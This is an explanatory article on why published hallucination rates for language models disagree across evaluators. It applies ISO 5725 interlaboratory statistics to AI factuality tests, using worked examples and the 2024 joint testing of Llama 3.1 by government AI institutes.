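# Reproducibility of AI Factuality Measurements Across Evaluators and Judging Methods

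## How hallucination rates are produced and why they can disagree

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false or unsupported statements, usually called hallucinations. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses, or of some subset of them, that a test counts as false or unsupported. Model developers, commercial testing firms and university groups publish these rates, and buyers consult them when choosing a model. The evaluator is the organisation that runs a test and publishes the rate, like a laboratory that is one of several measuring the same sample.

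Evaluators can publish very different rates for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2 are useful examples because several evaluators tested one or both around the start of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from its GPT-5.2 system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release, as reported by the news site AIgazine. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, tests how faithfully models summarise articles. In *HALLUHARD*, an academic team, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), asked models hard questions about law, research, medicine and programming over several turns of conversation. The team posts its results on the benchmark's site, *HalluHard*.

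| Model | Evaluator | Test and date | What the percentage counts | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI, via AIgazine | System card, December 2025 | Wrong claims | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI, via AIgazine | System card, December 2025 | Responses with at least one major error | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | *HalluHard* | First version, February 2026 | Claims without valid support (in programming, whole responses) | About 30% |
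| GPT-5 Thinking | OpenAI, via AIgazine | System card, December 2025 | Wrong claims | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | OpenAI, via AIgazine | System card, December 2025 | Responses with at least one major error | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | Vectara | Second-generation leaderboard, late 2025 | Summaries that the article does not support | Above 10% |

For GPT-5.2, the highest rate is more than thirty times the lowest. HalluHard reports the 30% as a single rounded figure for GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both with web search, so it is too imprecise for close comparisons. Rounding does not explain a gap this large.

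These numbers could all be correct. OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.2, 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, differ sevenfold, and most of that gap could be arithmetic, because a single wrong claim is enough for a response to count as containing an error. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with only seven or eight claims would have about a 5.8% chance of containing an error. The real relation is looser, since errors cluster and the response figure covers only major ones. A reader who sees the two figures in separate headlines could easily mistake one developer's claim-level and response-level rates for conflicting results from two laboratories.

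### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination rates can disagree partly because the field has not settled on one working definition of "hallucination", as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) found in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. Their own definition covers any statement, presented without qualifying language, that a human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination if the model cites no adequate source for it, and a suitably hedged false statement may not count as one.

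*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws a stricter distinction, based on what the evaluator compares the response with. It defines *factuality* as correctness against an established outside source, and *hallucination* as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the input. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input or adds something the input does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither confirm nor refute it. *Faithfulness* to a source is the opposite of intrinsic hallucination, and means that everything in the response follows from the document the model was given.

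Factuality differs from both hallucination and faithfulness, even in ordinary cases. Suppose a model's training texts end in 2023 and a user asks in December 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. "Tokyo" is false, because Paris hosted the games that summer, but it is consistent with the training texts. Bang and colleagues would call this a failure of factuality but not a hallucination. If a model instead adds a true fact to its summary of an article that never mentions it, the summary is factually correct but unfaithful to the article.

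They insist on separating hallucination from factuality because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge, whereas giving it up-to-date documents can improve its factuality. They also point out that the truth about the world changes over time and can be disputed.

The argument is good but hard to apply in measurement, because an evaluator usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models have been trained on it. Their short-question test then checks whether an answer matches a stored one, as a factuality test does, and differs mainly in its choice of questions and its separate treatment of refusals. Most published "hallucination rates" do not distinguish hallucination from factuality at all, so readers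 cannot tell from the label alone which of the three properties a rate describes.

### Three kinds of test

In a closed-book test, the model answers factual questions from memory, without documents or search. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a prominent example from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The firm's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct.

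In the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. When Argon failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 4% of the time and otherwise abstained or gave a partial answer. The rate is therefore not the percentage of all Argon's answers that were wrong.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The page does not define the percentage, which could be a share of claims, responses or something else. Nothing published supports reading Argon's 4% and Astra's 4.2% as evidence that the two models hallucinate at similar rates.

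In a grounded test, the evaluator gives the model a document and checks whether the response uses only information from it, so the model doesn't need to rely on memory. For its leaderboard, Vectara asks models to write a short summary of each of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If the model refuses to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of answered articles separately.

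Vectara's hallucination rate has little to do with how much a model knows. It was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model and a strong reasoner, and 3.3% for the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The leaderboard also kept its name when its test changed. Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with longer, harder ones and revised the prompt, and rates came out much higher, as the company had intended.

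The third kind deals with long answers. Because these can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, the evaluator splits them into claims and checks each one. HalluHard starts from 950 questions. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. For law, research and medicine, the evaluator samples five claims from each response, searches the web for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists, the citation is correct and the source supports what the model wrote.

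The team's worked example fails the second check. A model states that SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cites the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the citation is accurate, but SimpleQA's criteria require answers that do not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination. A closed-book test would not have produced this error because it does not require citations.

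On the tasks with citations, models also did worse in later turns of a conversation because they built on their own earlier mistakes, with between 3% and 20% of incorrect references reappearing. An evaluator who tested only the first turn would report a lower hallucination rate for the same model.

### One question from start to finish

Producing a hallucination rate from a set of questions takes several steps, and the evaluator makes a choice at each. One sample question in HalluLens is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?"

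Hallucination rates depend partly on how evaluators choose their questions. Bang and colleagues sorted 44,754 Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, judged by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. They drew 500 pages from each level, picked a section of each at random and had a language model write a question about it. For one test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead used real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It warns that error rates on such a set should be much higher than in everyday use. These two tests will give different rates even if every later step is identical.

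The next step is to write the reference answer, which is stored and later compared with the model's response. In HalluLens, a language model also writes this answer, in a separate step, from the same section of the page. HalluLens reports that 2.8% of the answers in a checked sample were incorrect. A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. The question about who relieved MacArthur can be read in two ways, because President Truman dismissed him and General Matthew Ridgway took over his command. If the reference answer gives only one of these names, a model that gives the other is correct but may still add to the hallucination rate.

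Then the evaluator writes the prompt, the full text that the model receives. It can contain only the question, or it can include instructions to admit ignorance, cite sources or answer in one word. Vectara instructs the model not to use internal knowledge and gives it the exact sentence to use when declining. Such wording can change how often a model abstains, and therefore how often it errs. The evaluator also decides whether the model may search the web and how long it may reason before answering.

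Suppose the model responds, "I believe it was Matthew Ridgway, though I'm not certain." Most systems choose their words partly at random, so it might respond differently if asked again. The evaluator can use this single response or ask several times.

A judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, then decides whether the response is correct, wrong or unsupported. HalluLens first checks whether the tested model refused to answer. A judge could count the hedged sentence about Ridgway as an attempt or an abstention, depending on its instructions. A judge that sees only the reference answer may also reach a different verdict from one that can search the web and discover that "relieved" has two meanings.

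A scoring rule turns several thousand verdicts into a percentage, which depends heavily on the denominator. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 4% of the HalluLens questions and answered 53% correctly, leaving about 43% wrong. Bang and colleagues divide the wrong answers by the questions the model attempted and report 45%. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which would give roughly 91%.

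The evaluator also has to decide which result to publish. Bang and colleagues report the average of three trials. A note on OpenAI's launch page for Astra reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning the company reports the best result across several settings for how long the model reasons. Both choices are defensible, but a maximum and an average are different statistics, and putting them in the same table column hides the difference.

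### Kitchen scales and the vocabulary of measurement

Measurement science has terms for the ways hallucination rates can go wrong. To illustrate them, suppose several households weigh the same bag of flour, each on its own kitchen scale.

The *measurand* is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. "The weight of the flour" is ambiguous because it could include the packaging. If one household weighs the flour in its paper bag and another tips it into a bowl first, their readings will differ even if both scales are perfect.

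*Bias* is a systematic difference from the true or accepted value. If a scale always reads 30 grams too high, weighing the same flour ten times will not reveal the error. OpenAI had a similar problem with HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It published scores for Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised them on September 22 after discovering a misconfiguration. Repeating the test with the same setup would most likely have reproduced the faulty scores.

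*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one household weighs the same bag repeatedly on the same scale. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different households weigh it, each with its own scale and habits. Good repeatability is weak evidence of reproducibility. Bang and colleagues found that their short-question results for a given model varied little over three runs, with an average standard deviation below 1.01%, even though they generated new questions for each run. This is reassuring about their procedure, but it doesn't show what another team would get with its own question writer, prompt and judge.

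Two published hallucination rates can disagree because the evaluators measured different quantities. They can also disagree because the evaluators tried to measure the same quantity, but systematic or random error affected their results.

The GPT-5 rates in the table differ mostly because they measure different things. OpenAI counted errors in answers to prompts that imitate ordinary ChatGPT use, while Vectara counted summaries that made claims the source article didn't support. More questions or better judges would make each rate more precise but would not, and should not, make the rates agree.

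An episode at Astra's launch looks more like the second sort, and it involved only one evaluator. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch page. Early in the afternoon of September 3, the page listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and by the following evening it was 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That much noise is tolerable on a test where models score 60% or 70%, but it is about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

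Noise between runs may not fully explain the differences either. Both models' rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned exactly to their earlier values. That pattern suggests a change in something the two tests shared, such as the judge, the questions or the reasoning setting, though both rates could also have moved the same way by chance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or be certain that the 2% and the 4.2% measure the same thing.

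Most disagreements between evaluators mix the two causes. HalluHard's 30% hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's 0.8% come from different questions, prompts and judges, and HalluHard also counts true claims as errors when their citations fail. The published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if both teams had set out to measure the same thing. To find out, several evaluators would have to agree on what to measure, then each run the test independently.

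## How laboratories measure their own disagreement

Testing laboratories faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. If two laboratories report different amounts of sulfur in the same steel, their customers need to know whether the difference is larger than normal for that kind of measurement. Laboratories find out by running an interlaboratory study, in which each one measures the same material by the same written method and a statistician calculates how far apart their results tend to be.

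The international guide to these studies is ISO 5725, a series of standards. Part 2, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2019), describes the basic study, and ISO (2025) reissued it with only minor corrections. The series divides accuracy into *trueness*, which is how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, and *precision*, which is how close the results are to one another. The basic study measures only precision, so four kitchen scales that all read 30 grams too high would show high precision despite their shared error.

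### Running the study

The study starts with a document that sets out in full detail how to take the measurement, as part 1 of the series requires (ISO, 1994). If laboratories follow the document and still disagree widely, it may be too vague, so the study tests the written method as well as the people using it.

One laboratory prepares the material and sends samples of the same batch to all participants. The samples have to stay identical until each laboratory measures them, which can mean sealing powders in ampoules or shipping blood deep-frozen. The study can include batches at several levels, such as low, medium and high concentrations, because laboratories may agree better at one level than at another.

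Each laboratory then measures every sample the same number of times under repeatability conditions, with the same operator and equipment, a short interval between measurements and no recalibration. The repeats have to be independent. An operator who remembers the first reading may unconsciously shift the second towards it, so organisers sometimes code the samples to hide which ones are duplicates. ISO also asks for operators who do this work routinely, because the study is meant to show what differences occur in actual testing.

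ISO defines a "laboratory" as a combination of operator, equipment and test site. One organisation can therefore count as several laboratories if it has several operators with independent equipment. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, sets a minimum of five laboratories for meaningful statistics, and its guidelines call for eight.

### Screening for outliers

An invented example shows the calculations. Suppose four AI evaluators each run the same hallucination test three times on the same model.

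| Evaluator (invented) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 21% | 22% | 21% | 1.0 |
| B | 24% | 25% | 26% | 25% | 1.0 |
| C | 30% | 31% | 32% | 31% | 1.0 |
| D | 22% | 23% | 24% | 23% | 1.0 |

Whole numbers keep the sums easy. In a real study, ISO would want more decimals.

The statistician first looks for outliers, which may come from a mistyped number or misconfigured equipment. *Cochran's test* checks whether one laboratory's repeated results vary too much. It divides the largest laboratory variance (the squared standard deviation) by the sum of all the laboratories' variances. Here the result is 1/4, or 0.25, the lowest value possible with four laboratories. Only a value above about 0.77 would be suspicious at the 5% level.

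*Grubbs' test* checks whether one laboratory's average is too far from the others. CIPAC's *The Outlier Tests according to Grubbs*, a guide for pesticide analysis, defines the test value as the distance from the overall mean to the most extreme laboratory average, divided by the standard deviation of the averages. Evaluator C is 6 points above the overall mean of 25%, and the four averages have a standard deviation of 4.32, so the test value is 1.39. This is below the critical value of 1.48 for four laboratories at the 5% level, so C is not excluded as an outlier.

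C's pass is only weak reassurance, because with four laboratories the test value can never exceed 1.5, however far one laboratory's result is from the others. If C had averaged 40%, its value would have been 1.47 and it would still have passed.

Charts of *Mandel's h and k* show similar information. For each laboratory, h is how far its average lies above or below the overall mean, in units of the standard deviation of the averages, and k is its own scatter relative to the typical scatter. In the example, h is −0.93 for A, 0 for B, 1.39 for C and −0.46 for D, and k is 1 for all four. The charts are most useful when a study covers several levels. A laboratory with a high h at every level probably has a consistent bias, whereas one with a high k has trouble repeating its own results.

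Fields treat outliers differently. ECISS's *Guideline for statistical data treatment of inter laboratory tests for validation*, written for steel analysis, calls for removing a laboratory if its values fail Cochran's or Grubbs' test at the 99% level. OIV's *Protocol for the design, conducts and interpretation of collaborative studies*, from the international wine organisation, includes a revision that moved the criterion from 1% to 2.5%, making removal easier. Part 5 of the ISO series, which ISO (2025) updated, describes robust methods that limit the influence of extreme results, so nobody has to decide which ones to exclude.

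### Splitting the variance

ISO's model treats each result as a sum of three terms:

y = m + B + e

Here y is one result, such as a hallucination rate from a single run, and m is the general mean over all laboratories. B is the laboratory's bias relative to that mean, and it stays the same each time the laboratory repeats the test. The last term, e, is random error, which is different every time. Only a comparison of several laboratories can reveal B.

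Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision Under ISO 5725*, give the standard estimators. When every laboratory runs the test n times, they amount to this:

- s_r² = the average of the laboratories' own variances
- s_L² = the variance of the laboratory means − s_r²/n
- s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, measures the scatter within a laboratory. The between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, measures how much laboratories' biases differ, and the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, combines the two. The second line includes a subtraction because averages of three noisy runs would differ slightly even if no laboratory were biased.

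In the example, every evaluator has a variance of 1, so s_r² = 1. The four evaluators' means differ from the overall mean by −4, 0, +6 and −2 points. The squares of these differences add up to 56, and dividing by three (one fewer than the number of evaluators) gives a variance of 18.67. Subtracting 1/3 gives s_L² = 18.33, and adding s_r² gives s_R² = 19.33. The standard deviations are 1.0 for s_r, 4.3 for s_L and 4.4 for s_R. About 95% of s_R² comes from differences between evaluators.

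In *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026) analysed lung-fluid tests that five laboratories ran on rats. For one enzyme, the between-laboratory variance was 1.35 and the repeatability variance was 0.119, on a logarithmic scale. For total protein, the between-laboratory variance was 0.025 and the repeatability variance was 0.086. The laboratories' disagreements were therefore mostly systematic for the enzyme and mostly random for total protein, so the precision of one test is a poor guide to that of another.

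"Reproducibility" has another meaning in factories. In a gauge study, where several operators measure the same parts with a measuring device, engineers use the word for the variation between operators alone. As Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki point out, this corresponds to ISO's between-laboratory variance, s_L², and leaves out repeatability. The two definitions give similar results in the example (4.3 and 4.4 points). But if s_r were 3 points and s_L were 1 point, a gauge engineer would report a reproducibility of 1 point and a chemist following ISO would report 3.2.

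### How far apart two results should be

People usually compare two results at a time, so ISO converts the standard deviations into limits on the difference between them. Part 6, published in 1994 and confirmed in 2022, contains the derivation, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2003) reprints it unchanged. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of σ√2. For a normal distribution, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 times that figure, or about 2.77σ. ISO rounds the multiplier to 2.8 as a rule of thumb for non-statisticians.

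The *repeatability limit* is r = 2.8 s_r, or 2.8 points in the example. Two runs by the same evaluator should differ by no more than this 95% of the time. The *reproducibility limit* is R = 2.8 s_R, or 12.3 points, and applies to single runs by two different evaluators. If D reports 22% and C reports 30%, the gap is within the reproducibility limit and gives no reason to think that the model changed or that either evaluator made a mistake. The same 8-point gap between two runs by D would call for an investigation because it exceeds the repeatability limit.

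OpenAI has published no such limit for the internal benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra's rate briefly changed at launch, so readers could not use r to check whether ordinary noise explained the change.

Part 6 also covers what to do when two repeats differ by more than r. If the test is cheap, the laboratory runs it twice more. It reports the mean of all four results if their range is at most 3.6 times s_r, and the median otherwise. Suppose B got 24% and 28%, then 25% and 26%. The range is 4 points, which is more than 3.6, so B would report the median, 25.5%, and should look for the cause of the scatter. Fixing the rule in advance also prevents B from picking the run it likes best.

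More runs barely improve comparisons between evaluators. Part 6 gives a formula for the difference between two laboratories' averages. In the example, averaging three runs at each laboratory lowers the limit only from 12.3 to 12.1 points. No number of runs would bring it below 12.0, because averaging removes e but not B.

Bias is less of a problem when one evaluator compares two models. If the evaluator's bias, B, is the same for both, it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. A leaderboard could therefore rank models fairly well even if every rate is off by several points. But the bias may not cancel, because a laboratory's bias can differ from level to level. A judge might, for example, be stricter with one model's writing style.

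The limits are uncertain, especially with so few laboratories. According to ISO's 1994 text, the true probability may differ considerably from 95% if fewer than 30 took part. An approximate formula in Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki, applied to the four invented evaluators, gives a 95% interval for s_R of about 2.5 to 15 points, so the reproducibility limit could be anywhere from about 7 to 43 points. Removing evaluator C alone lowers the estimated limit from 12.3 to 6.0 points. In simulations, Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki confirmed that very small studies and dominant between-laboratory variation are both difficult conditions, and the example has both.

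### Grading the laboratories

The studies described so far assess a method. *Proficiency testing* assesses the laboratories, and in the current edition of part 1, ISO (2023) leaves it to a separate standard, ISO 13528. An organiser sends the same sample to every participant, and participants often measure it by whatever method they normally use. This is closer to how AI evaluators work today, since each has its own test. The organiser then gives each result a z-score:

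z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for proficiency assessment

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate for the sample. The standard deviation is the spread the organiser considers acceptable, which may differ from the spread of participants' results. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2 is a warning, and one above 3 or below −3 requires action.

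Suppose the organiser of the invented study takes the overall mean, 25%, as the assigned value and allows a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The z-scores of the evaluators' averages are −1.6 for A, 0 for B, 2.4 for C and −0.8 for D, so only C gets a warning. Now suppose experts check every response by hand and find that the true rate is 31%. C's average is the only one that matches the true rate, so its score becomes 0. B's becomes −2.4, and A and D, at −4.0 and −3.2, need to take action.

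When the assigned value is based on consensus, a z-score shows only how far a participant is from the others. Scoring against a consensus also gives participants a reason to compare results. Thompson's (2006) harmonised protocol for chemistry laboratories includes a section on collusion and falsification. AI evaluators could match one another's results without colluding, because they can read one another's public leaderboards before they publish.

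### Yes-or-no verdicts

ISO 5725 applies only to results on a continuous scale, and a judge's verdict on one response is usually a category, such as correct or wrong. It does cover a single value calculated from a set of observations, so it can be applied to a hallucination rate over a thousand questions.

Unlike weights and lengths, rates have a scatter that depends on their size. If each run drew 1,875 new questions at random and a quarter of the responses were false, random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.0 point. At a rate of 2%, it would be 0.3 points. A repeatability limit from a test where models fail a quarter of the time is therefore far too loose for one where they fail 2% of the time. Interlaboratory studies address this by testing at several levels, which for AI tests would mean models with low, medium and high error rates. Reusing the same questions in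 every run reduces the scatter, because questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing to it.

Laboratories can also split the variance of a single question into variance within evaluators and variance between them. Suppose the four evaluators each ask the same question ten times, and their judges mark the response false 10, 9, 2 and 3 times. The overall share marked false is 60%, so the total variance of this yes-or-no result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Applying the same formula to each evaluator and averaging the results gives a variance of 0.115 within evaluators, which leaves 0.125 between them. About half of the disagreement is therefore systematic. This might happen with a question like who "relieved" General MacArthur, if some judges accept Ridgway and others accept only Truman.

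Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki describe a model for genetic tests that detect whether a substance is present. In this model, the probability of detection depends on the amount present and can differ between laboratories. The model doesn't include an explicit measure of repeatability, so it replaces only part of the ISO calculation.

### Earlier attempts to treat AI tests as instruments

AI researchers have borrowed these ideas. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, argued that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and that researchers should report its precision and resolution (the smallest difference it can detect), as they would for a micrometer. Their example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers scored AI systems on how closely each system's ranking of the pairs matched the average human ranking.

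Ratings of the same word pair typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. When Welty and colleagues collected new ratings with the original instructions, the new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.87, but some changed a lot. The average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. They estimated the instrument's resolution at 1.8 points, so if two pairs' scores differ by less than that, their order could easily be arbitrary.

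They then re-examined four published systems that had scored between 0.739 and 0.841. They scored each system against one human rater at a time, and the results overlapped so much that none of the six differences between systems was statistically significant. Welty and colleagues concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems, which is probably too strong. Their test treated the systems as if different people had rated each one, but the same raters served for all four, so a paired comparison would have removed much of the variation between raters. The order of the systems also stayed the same on two new sets of ratings, though it changed under another scoring method. But the scores shifted so much that the best system on one of the new sets scored lower than the worst had on the original. That is a reason for readers of hallucination rates to trust a benchmark's rankings more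 than its absolute numbers.

The choice of questions can also reverse rankings, judging by a study of software tests. Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021), in *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*, used ISO 5725 among other methods to compare two sets of automatic checks for the same programming tasks. The same program's score could differ by up to 60% depending on the set, even though both sets ran nearly all of the code in correct solutions. In an experiment at one company, programs for one task scored about 24 points lower than those for another task with one set of checks, and about 21 points higher with the other.

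*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) proposes a procedure for language research based on the vocabulary of measurement. The field had been using several conflicting definitions of "reproducibility". Under the procedure, researchers list the conditions of each measurement, such as the code, test data, computing environment and team. They measure the variation first with all conditions fixed and then with some of them changed. Belz summarises the results as a *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, with a correction for small samples.

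One of the examples is a program that grades essays by language learners. Five teams, including the original one, had published eight scores for its performance on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732. The mean was 0.704 and the standard deviation 0.026, for a coefficient of variation of 3.8%, which Belz considers high for an automatically computed score. Much of the spread came from details that few readers would ask about. One researcher ran the original code with the same random seed and test data and got 0.680 directly on a Mac but 0.722 inside a software container.

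Belz compares this with seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, whose coefficient of variation was 2.6%. Most of that variation arose because conservators had cleaned the ring, so later staff weighed a slightly different object. Two recent weighings on a bench scale both gave 88.1 grams, which is perfect repeatability, but two on a pocket scale gave 87.47 and 87.37 grams, more than half a gram lower.

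Belz's 3.8% pools all eight scores, so unlike ISO's calculation, it doesn't separate variation within each team from differences between teams. The coefficient of variation is also awkward for hallucination rates because it changes if evaluators report accuracy instead. In the invented example, an s_R of 4.4 points is 18% of the average hallucination rate of 25%. If the evaluators published accuracy, the same s_R would be only 6% of the 75% average, and the test would look three times as reproducible. In its 2023 edition, ISO advises caution with the coefficient and prefers the variance or standard deviation, which seems the better choice for hallucination rates.

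### Evaluators as laboratories

In an interlaboratory study of an AI test, the model under test would be the sample and the evaluator would be the laboratory. The questions, reference answers, prompt, model settings and scoring rule would belong to the written method. The judge and the code that runs the test would be the instrument.

Organisers would have to decide whether the written method also prescribes the judge. If every evaluator uses the same judge with the same instructions, s_L will probably be small, but any mistakes the judge makes will affect all the evaluators equally and become part of m, where the study cannot detect them. If each evaluator brings its own judge, differences between judges become part of B and increase s_L. Letting evaluators choose gives a more realistic picture of published rates, while prescribing the judge shows how well different teams can carry out one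 procedure. Organisers could also send out stored responses instead of access to the model, so that the study measures only the judging. Separating the effects of judges from those of prompts, questions and teams in a single study requires a statistical model with more than two sources of variance.

ISO designed the basic study for standardised methods that many laboratories already use, though it allows preliminary estimates for methods that haven't reached that stage. Most hallucination tests haven't reached it, since each evaluator tends to write its own.

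A bigger statistical difficulty is who takes part. The ISO calculation treats the participants as a sample of all the laboratories that might use the method, which is why R can apply to laboratories outside the study. Few organisations run large factuality tests, and those that volunteer for a joint study are unlikely to be typical. Even the government AI institutes that have tested models jointly are a small and similar group. An analyst can legitimately treat the participants as a fixed list instead and ask whether they differ from one another, but Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki explain that this provides no estimate of between-laboratory variance. The result would not help a reader compare two evaluators who weren't on the list.

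Evaluators also share more of their equipment than chemistry laboratories do. Several may use the same commercial model as a judge, the same open-source code and the same public questions, so their biases are correlated and the study underestimates how much evaluators disagree. If the biases of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated between-evaluator variance will on average be half the true value, and a true s_L of 6 points would appear as about 4.2. By ISO's definition of a laboratory, two organisations that use the same judge and code are closer to one laboratory with two operators. Counting them as two laboratories makes the study look larger but adds little information.

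Finally, the sample may not stay the same. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and a developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or the software around it without telling anyone. A change between two evaluators' tests would look like a difference in B, and a change between one evaluator's runs would inflate s_r. Reusing stored responses can instead push s_r towards zero without making the test more precise. It is therefore hard to verify that a hosted model meets ISO's requirement that samples remain identical until every laboratory has measured them. Organisers can reduce the risk by having all evaluators test within the same few hours. With an open-weight model, every evaluator can download the same file and check that it is identical, but the computing environment can still change the score by several points, as the essay-grading program showed.

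## Joint tests in which several institutes measured the same model

Three joint exercises by government institutes are probably the closest that AI testing has come to an interlaboratory study. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

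### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results in a short report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, so they chose public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy for current models. Their experts met weekly and recorded the settings they used.

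One benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, served as a hallucination test. The model reads a short passage and answers a question about it, but for about half of the questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so. A second benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school-level arithmetic problems, each with a single number as the answer.

| Institute | SQuAD 2.0 prompt | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after shared debugging |
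|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| UK | No examples, no reasoning, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 94.8% ± 0.6 |
| Singapore | Four examples, no reasoning, basic instructions | 77.5 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Standard deviation between institutes | | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

For an answerable question, the F1 score measures how closely the words of the response match the reference answer. For an unanswerable one, the model gets full marks if it declines and none if it answers. Two models could therefore both score 77.5 even if one invented answers to 10% of the unanswerable questions and the other to 25%, as long as the second did better on the answerable ones. Because F1 is not a hallucination rate, the three scores show that the institutes disagreed, but not by how much their hallucination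 rates would have differed.

The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores. Each institute published one result per benchmark, so the standard deviation corresponds to ISO's reproducibility standard deviation, s_R. On SQuAD 2.0, this implies a reproducibility limit of about 13 points.

The institutes' stated uncertainties are far smaller, between 0.3 and 0.6 points. They match the error expected from the choice of questions alone. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and a score of 94.8% on that many problems has a standard error of 0.6 points. This error is an estimate of how much the score might change with a different set of questions. All three institutes used the same questions, so it is almost no help in predicting another institute's score. For example, the UK reported 73.3 ± 0.4, while the US reported 82.7.

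Three laboratories give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 2.5 to 30 points on SQuAD 2.0 and about 0.5 to 5.5 points on GSM8K after debugging.

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Their first results still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. A parser is the code that picks the final answer out of a response. If it is written to accept "18" and the model writes "$18.00", it may mark a correct answer wrong. A token limit that is too low can cut the model off before it reaches its answer.

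Singapore's correction of 6.3 points amounts to about 83 problems and lowered its measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%. A mistake of that size on a hallucination leaderboard could easily change which model a buyer picks. The standard outlier test would not have caught it, because Singapore's first result has a Grubbs value of 1.12, just below the critical value of about 1.15 for three laboratories.

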